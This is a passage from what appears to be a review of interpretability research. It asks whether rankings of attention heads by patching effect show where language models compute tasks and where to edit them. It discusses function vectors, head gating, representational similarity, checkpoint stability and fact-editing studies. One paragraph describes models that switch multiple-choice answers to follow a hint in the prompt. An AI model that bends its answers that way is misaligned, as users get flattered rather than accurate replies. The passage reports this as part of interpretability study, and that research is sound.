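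The next table compares the methods when each selects 10% of the heads. The effect is the average proportional change in the bias ratio, and the times are for the full search.

| Way of choosing heads | GPT-2 medium: effect | GPT-2 medium: minutes | Llama-3.2-1B: effect | Llama-3.2-1B: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.190 | 21 | 0.322 | 51 |
| Highest single-head effects | 0.374 | 8 | 0.279 | 27 |
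| Greedy search | 0.391 | 1,002 | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient search | 0.381 | 5 | 0.752 | 6 |

In GPT-2 medium, the heads with the highest single effects do almost as well as the greedy set, as expected on a task where effects nearly add. In Llama-3.2-1B, they do worse than the best of 1,000 random sets. The set found by gradient search has more than twice the effect of either, although the ratio can exaggerate such gains. But on a second set of gender-bias sentences, the gradient search did worse in Llama-3.2-1B, giving 0.366 compared with 0.450 for the heads with the highest single effects.

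Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use a similar set of dials, called gates, without a second prompt. Each gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the gates so that the frozen model predicts the right text as well as possible. The gate on a head that doesn't matter could end up at any value, so the researchers fit the gates twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A gate stays near 1 both times if its head helps, stays near 0 both times if its head interferes, and moves with the push if its head is irrelevant.

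Nam and colleagues repeated this ten times from different random starts, on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the set of heads counted as helpful varied widely between runs. On questions about syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4% of the heads counted as helpful in all ten runs, while 68.5% did in at least one. On mathematics the figures were 25.3% and 75.0%. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, and that each set is enough for the task. On that view, a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so no single ranking can be correct.

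The wide gap between "all ten" and "at least one" could also come partly from the fitting procedure. If several heads are interchangeable, a small push towards 0 will close some of their gates more or less at random. The gap would still be evidence of redundancy, but it wouldn't mean that the intact model switches between separate circuits.

Nam and colleagues also compared their gates with AIE scores in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using six tasks from Todd and colleagues. Heads with an AIE at least three standard deviations above the mean nearly always had high helpfulness scores, but so did many heads with a low AIE. They conclude that single-head patching rarely picks out unhelpful heads but misses many helpful ones. The number it misses is uncertain because they used each head's highest helpfulness score over ten runs per task, so a head that helped in only one run could still score high.

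## What a high score locates

Even a complete list of helpful heads would show only where inserting a clean output changes the answer. The model may compute that answer elsewhere, and the heads that represent the task most clearly may have no effect on the answer.

### Carrying a task and executing it

Function vectors have almost no effect when added late in a model. Todd and colleagues infer from this that the top heads provide a signal that identifies the task, and that nonlinear computation in later layers carries out the task.

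Antonyms show why something has to happen after the addition. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ turned any word's vector into the vector for its opposite. Then

$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}, \quad\text{so}\quad 2v = 0.$$

A single function vector makes GPT-J produce opposites for many different words. Later layers must do more than add this vector to the query, because adding it twice would have to return the original word, which is only possible if the vector is zero.

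Todd and colleagues also built new function vectors by arithmetic. They added the vector for copying the last item of a list to the vector for giving the capital of the first country, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the result gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model saw ten examples of that task. This suggests that the vectors carry separate signals for which item to use and what to do with it. The same arithmetic worked poorly for translating the last word, where the new vector was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples.

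The late drop is weaker evidence about where execution happens. The vector works at layer 26 of Llama 2 70B but much less well after layer 48, which suggests that some necessary step takes place between those layers. The last third of the model may do little more than pass on the result. A simpler explanation could be that the residual stream accumulates the output of every layer, so a vector of fixed size may be too small to matter by the end. Scaling the vector to the size of the stream at each layer would test this.

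The drop also doesn't show whether heads or MLPs carry out the task. Todd and colleagues scored only heads, so no MLP could appear in their ranking, however much it contributed. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that the same model, GPT-J, relies mostly on MLPs at the last token when it adds two numbers. Patching 11 of its 28 MLPs, all in the second half of the model, achieves 95% of the effect of patching all of them. A head ranking for addition could find the heads that bring the two numbers to the last token, but it would miss most of the calculation.

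Adding MLPs to the ranking would not necessarily show which components are specific to a task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every circuit it examined, across all its tasks, included every MLP. A component that every task needs may be essential to the antonym task without doing anything specific to it.

Carrying a signal and computing with it can also differ in how concentrated they are. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines models that track a changing state under the rules of two mathematical groups, Q8 and D8. In both cases, editing one or two directions of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream was enough to change the stored state. The route that updated the state differed greatly between the two groups. In Q8, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's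 effect on the next state. In D8, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%. A few high-scoring heads could likewise deliver a compact task signal to a computation spread over much of the model.

### Causing an answer and representing a concept

Opiełka and colleagues asked whether the heads that affect the answer also represent a concept such as "antonym" the same way in every prompt format. They searched for heads with format-independent representations using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity.

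They recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts, which covered seven concepts in three formats. For every pair of prompts, they computed the cosine similarity of the head's two outputs and labelled the pair 1 if the prompts shared a concept and 0 if they did not. A head's RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the similarities and the labels.

The invented example below has four prompts, which form six pairs.

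| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended and multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plural, open-ended and multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym and plural, both open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym and plural, both multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
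| **RSA score** | | **1.0** | **−0.5** |

Head A groups the prompts by concept and head B groups them by format. RSA involves no intervention, so head A would score 1.0 even if no later layer used its output.

Opiełka and colleagues compared the top heads by RSA with the top heads by AIE. The table also shows the average overlap between two random lists, which is $k^2/N$ for lists of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads.

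| Model | Shared in top 20 | By chance | Shared in top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-20 lists have almost no heads in common, so the heads with the most effect on the answer are mostly not the ones that represent the concept most consistently. The two properties are still somewhat related, since the top-100 lists share about three to seven times as many heads as random lists would, perhaps partly because both sets cluster in similar layers.

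Function vectors depend heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90. The split remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter. It also remained when the researchers used only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, so the same heads produce very different outputs in different formats.

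Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" instead of "antonym". But near-orthogonal vectors can still share a concept if their format parts are much larger than their concept parts. Suppose each vector has a format part of length 10 and a concept part of length 2, with all the different parts at right angles to one another. Two vectors for the same concept in different formats then have a cosine similarity of 4/104, or 0.04, although their concept parts are identical. Two vectors for different concepts in the same format have a similarity of 100/104, or 0.96.

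Patching across formats suggests that some of the signal is shared. The researchers tried all six combinations of source and target format and compared the top five heads from each with the usual top five. With open-ended prompts as the target, three or four of the five matched, and the highest AIE was between 0.12 and 0.41. With multiple-choice prompts as the target, only one or two matched, and the highest AIE was 0.02 or less. None of the top five RSA heads appeared in the top five for any combination. The causal ranking is therefore not just a product of patching within one format, although the evidence is thin for multiple-choice targets.

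A steering test shows how the two sets of heads differ. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top RSA heads to make "concept vectors". They then gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three antonym examples, two English–French translation examples and a query, and added either a function vector or a concept vector for antonyms. For the query "salty", the unsteered model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability with steering.

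| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French function vector promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice one promoted the bracket that precedes an answer letter. The concept vector promoted the English antonym every time. These results come from a single query, and the researchers had chosen the strength and number of heads using antonym prompts. But across the seven concepts, concept vectors also had more consistent effects than function vectors when the format changed, although function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched.

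Concept vectors did almost nothing when added to a query without examples. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, whereas function vectors can trigger a task without examples. A head's AIE would not reflect this strengthening because it is measured on prompts whose examples no longer show the task. An RSA head with a near-zero AIE may therefore still have a role on an ordinary prompt, where interactions with other heads can change its effect.

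### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier and colleagues applied a similar comparison to human brain recordings. In an earlier experiment, people had completed eight abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, while researchers recorded their brain activity by EEG. Pinier and colleagues measured how much the signal at the front of the scalp differed between each pair of patterns. A language model's attention head got a high brain score if its outputs differed between the same pairs.

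Across 17 models, the correlation between brain scores and patching scores averaged only .017, and the highest in any model was .077. Brain scores correlated more strongly but less consistently with RSA scores for the abstract pattern, with values from −.20 to .33. The human data give only 28 pairs of patterns, averaged over participants, so noise could have weakened all these correlations. But noise alone would not explain why the highest correlation was .33 with RSA scores and only .077 with patching scores.

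Removing heads in order of brain score lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so these heads are of some use. The extra loss peaked at 12.8 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for heads ranked by patching.

Some of the heads with high brain scores attend to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call heads with this attention profile novelty heads. In all 17 models, their attention matched where people looked. Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fit the profile lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. In five of the eight patterns, the unique symbol is also the right answer, and FV heads attend to it on those patterns too. A head's attention is therefore a poor guide to whether the model depends on that head.

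In a related test, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs every time.

### Whether the same heads stay on top

If a ranking located a function in a lasting way, the same heads should stay near the top as a model trains. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the top-ten heads of two training checkpoints barely overlapped, which looks like strong evidence against this stability. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random lists.

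Two lists of ten that share one head have a Jaccard index of 1/19, or about 0.053. Sheng and Fu averaged over nine tasks, so their average of 0.00585 means the lists shared one head on one task and none on the other eight. They got the same figure whether they ranked heads by replacing outputs with averages or by patching in outputs from a different prompt. Both methods disturb a working model, so neither ranking is an AIE ranking.

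Sheng and Fu trained two versions of an eight-layer transformer with 1,024 heads to predict steps of simple synthetic proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. One version was dense, and in the other they forced 75% of the weights to be zero. The two checkpoints being compared are the final models of each version after reinforcement learning.

Head numbers don't carry over between separately trained models. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with all their weights, leaves a transformer's output unchanged. Two models could therefore learn the same mechanism in heads with different numbers, and their top-ten lists would overlap no more than expected by chance. In a pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined in detail, the two models followed a similar path from reading the prompt to choosing a proof step, but through different components. The low overlap doesn't show that the mechanism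 changed, or that rankings are unstable within one model.

The same study shows that high overlap can also be misleading. When Sheng and Fu selected heads by counting their connections in an extracted circuit, the Jaccard index was 0.666 on successful examples. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.028. An AIE ranking rarely has exact ties at the top, but a list long enough to include the many heads with scores near zero would depend largely on small errors.

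Checkpoints from a single run are a better test, because each head keeps its identity. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia measurements, strong FV heads appeared only about 11% of the way through training, so the ranking must change early on. Later changes could be much smaller. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It studies models that change their answer to a multiple-choice question because the prompt hints at one. Heads that attend to the hinted letter already existed before post-training. This is evidence that attention patterns last, but the study did not patch single heads in the earlier models, so it does not show whether causal rankings last too. In the three models for which it lists such heads, only one of them was among the top eight by patching.

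### Whether location shows where to edit

Many researchers try to locate a behaviour so that they can change it. Fact-editing methods such as ROME change the weights of an MLP so that a model gives a new answer, such as that Paris is in Italy. ROME's designers chose the layer with causal tracing, which produces a denoising score like the AIE but for MLP layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

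In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether edits to a layer work best for the facts that tracing locates there, as they should if location guides editing. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between edit success and the tracing result was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

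Average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing results had little variation to explain. This complicates the statistical analysis, but it also supports the main conclusion, because an edit can succeed at a layer that seems to hold little of the fact. When Hase and colleagues made the editing problem more like causal tracing, by making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, tracing results did become related to edit success. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing result.

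Later work suggests that the relation between tracing scores and edit success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was .98 in LLaDA but .33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. Researchers still use tracing, though sometimes loosely. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes it as a way to identify the layer to edit or to justify a fixed choice of layer.

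The closest test for attention heads is by Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They reproduced a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a vector at 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method picks the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the method's standard vectors, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these trained edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, but so did random sets of 16. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of those single-head edits matched that result.

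A successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream, and a well-chosen vector can influence later layers from many places. A fair comparison with random heads needs equally good edits at both sets of heads. Wang and Veitch chose their heads with a classifier instead of ranking them by average indirect effect (AIE), so their result doesn't show that high-AIE heads are no better than random ones, but the same control would apply to high-AIE heads.

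In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found that a behaviour can be clearly located and still resist editing. They studied errors in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. In all five models they tested, MLPs in roughly the last quarter of the network contributed most to the sign. To reverse the sign, they subtracted a single direction from the residual stream. This flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, although Phi-4's errors were at least as clearly located. About 15 of Phi-4's layers pushed towards the chosen sign, and that sign's lead over the other was several times larger than in Llama. An edit's success can depend more on how many components contribute to a behaviour, and how strongly they favour one answer, than on where they are.

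Knowing where a fact is stored can still help a method remove it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into randomly chosen subsets of models' weights, so that the right location was known, then tested methods for removing the details. They scored each method by the chance that it altered a weight from the right subset more than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in a one-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915, and later training brought back fewer addresses. The advantage did not extend to every type of detail, and real models may store facts less neatly.

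There is also evidence that selecting components helps when changing activations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.96% from steering selected activations in Gemma2-9B-it, compared with 79.08% from steering random ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a chosen set of attention heads can remove a targeted capability.

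The evidence so far supports using a ranking to decide which components to try first, but it doesn't show that those components are the best place for an edit. None of these studies chose its edits with an AIE ranking. The top heads by AIE make much better function vectors than random heads, but inserting a function vector is nearly the same operation as the patching used to select them. Changing the weights is a different operation, so it needs a separate test that compares the top-ranked heads with random heads in the same layers, with equal effort to find a good edit for each.
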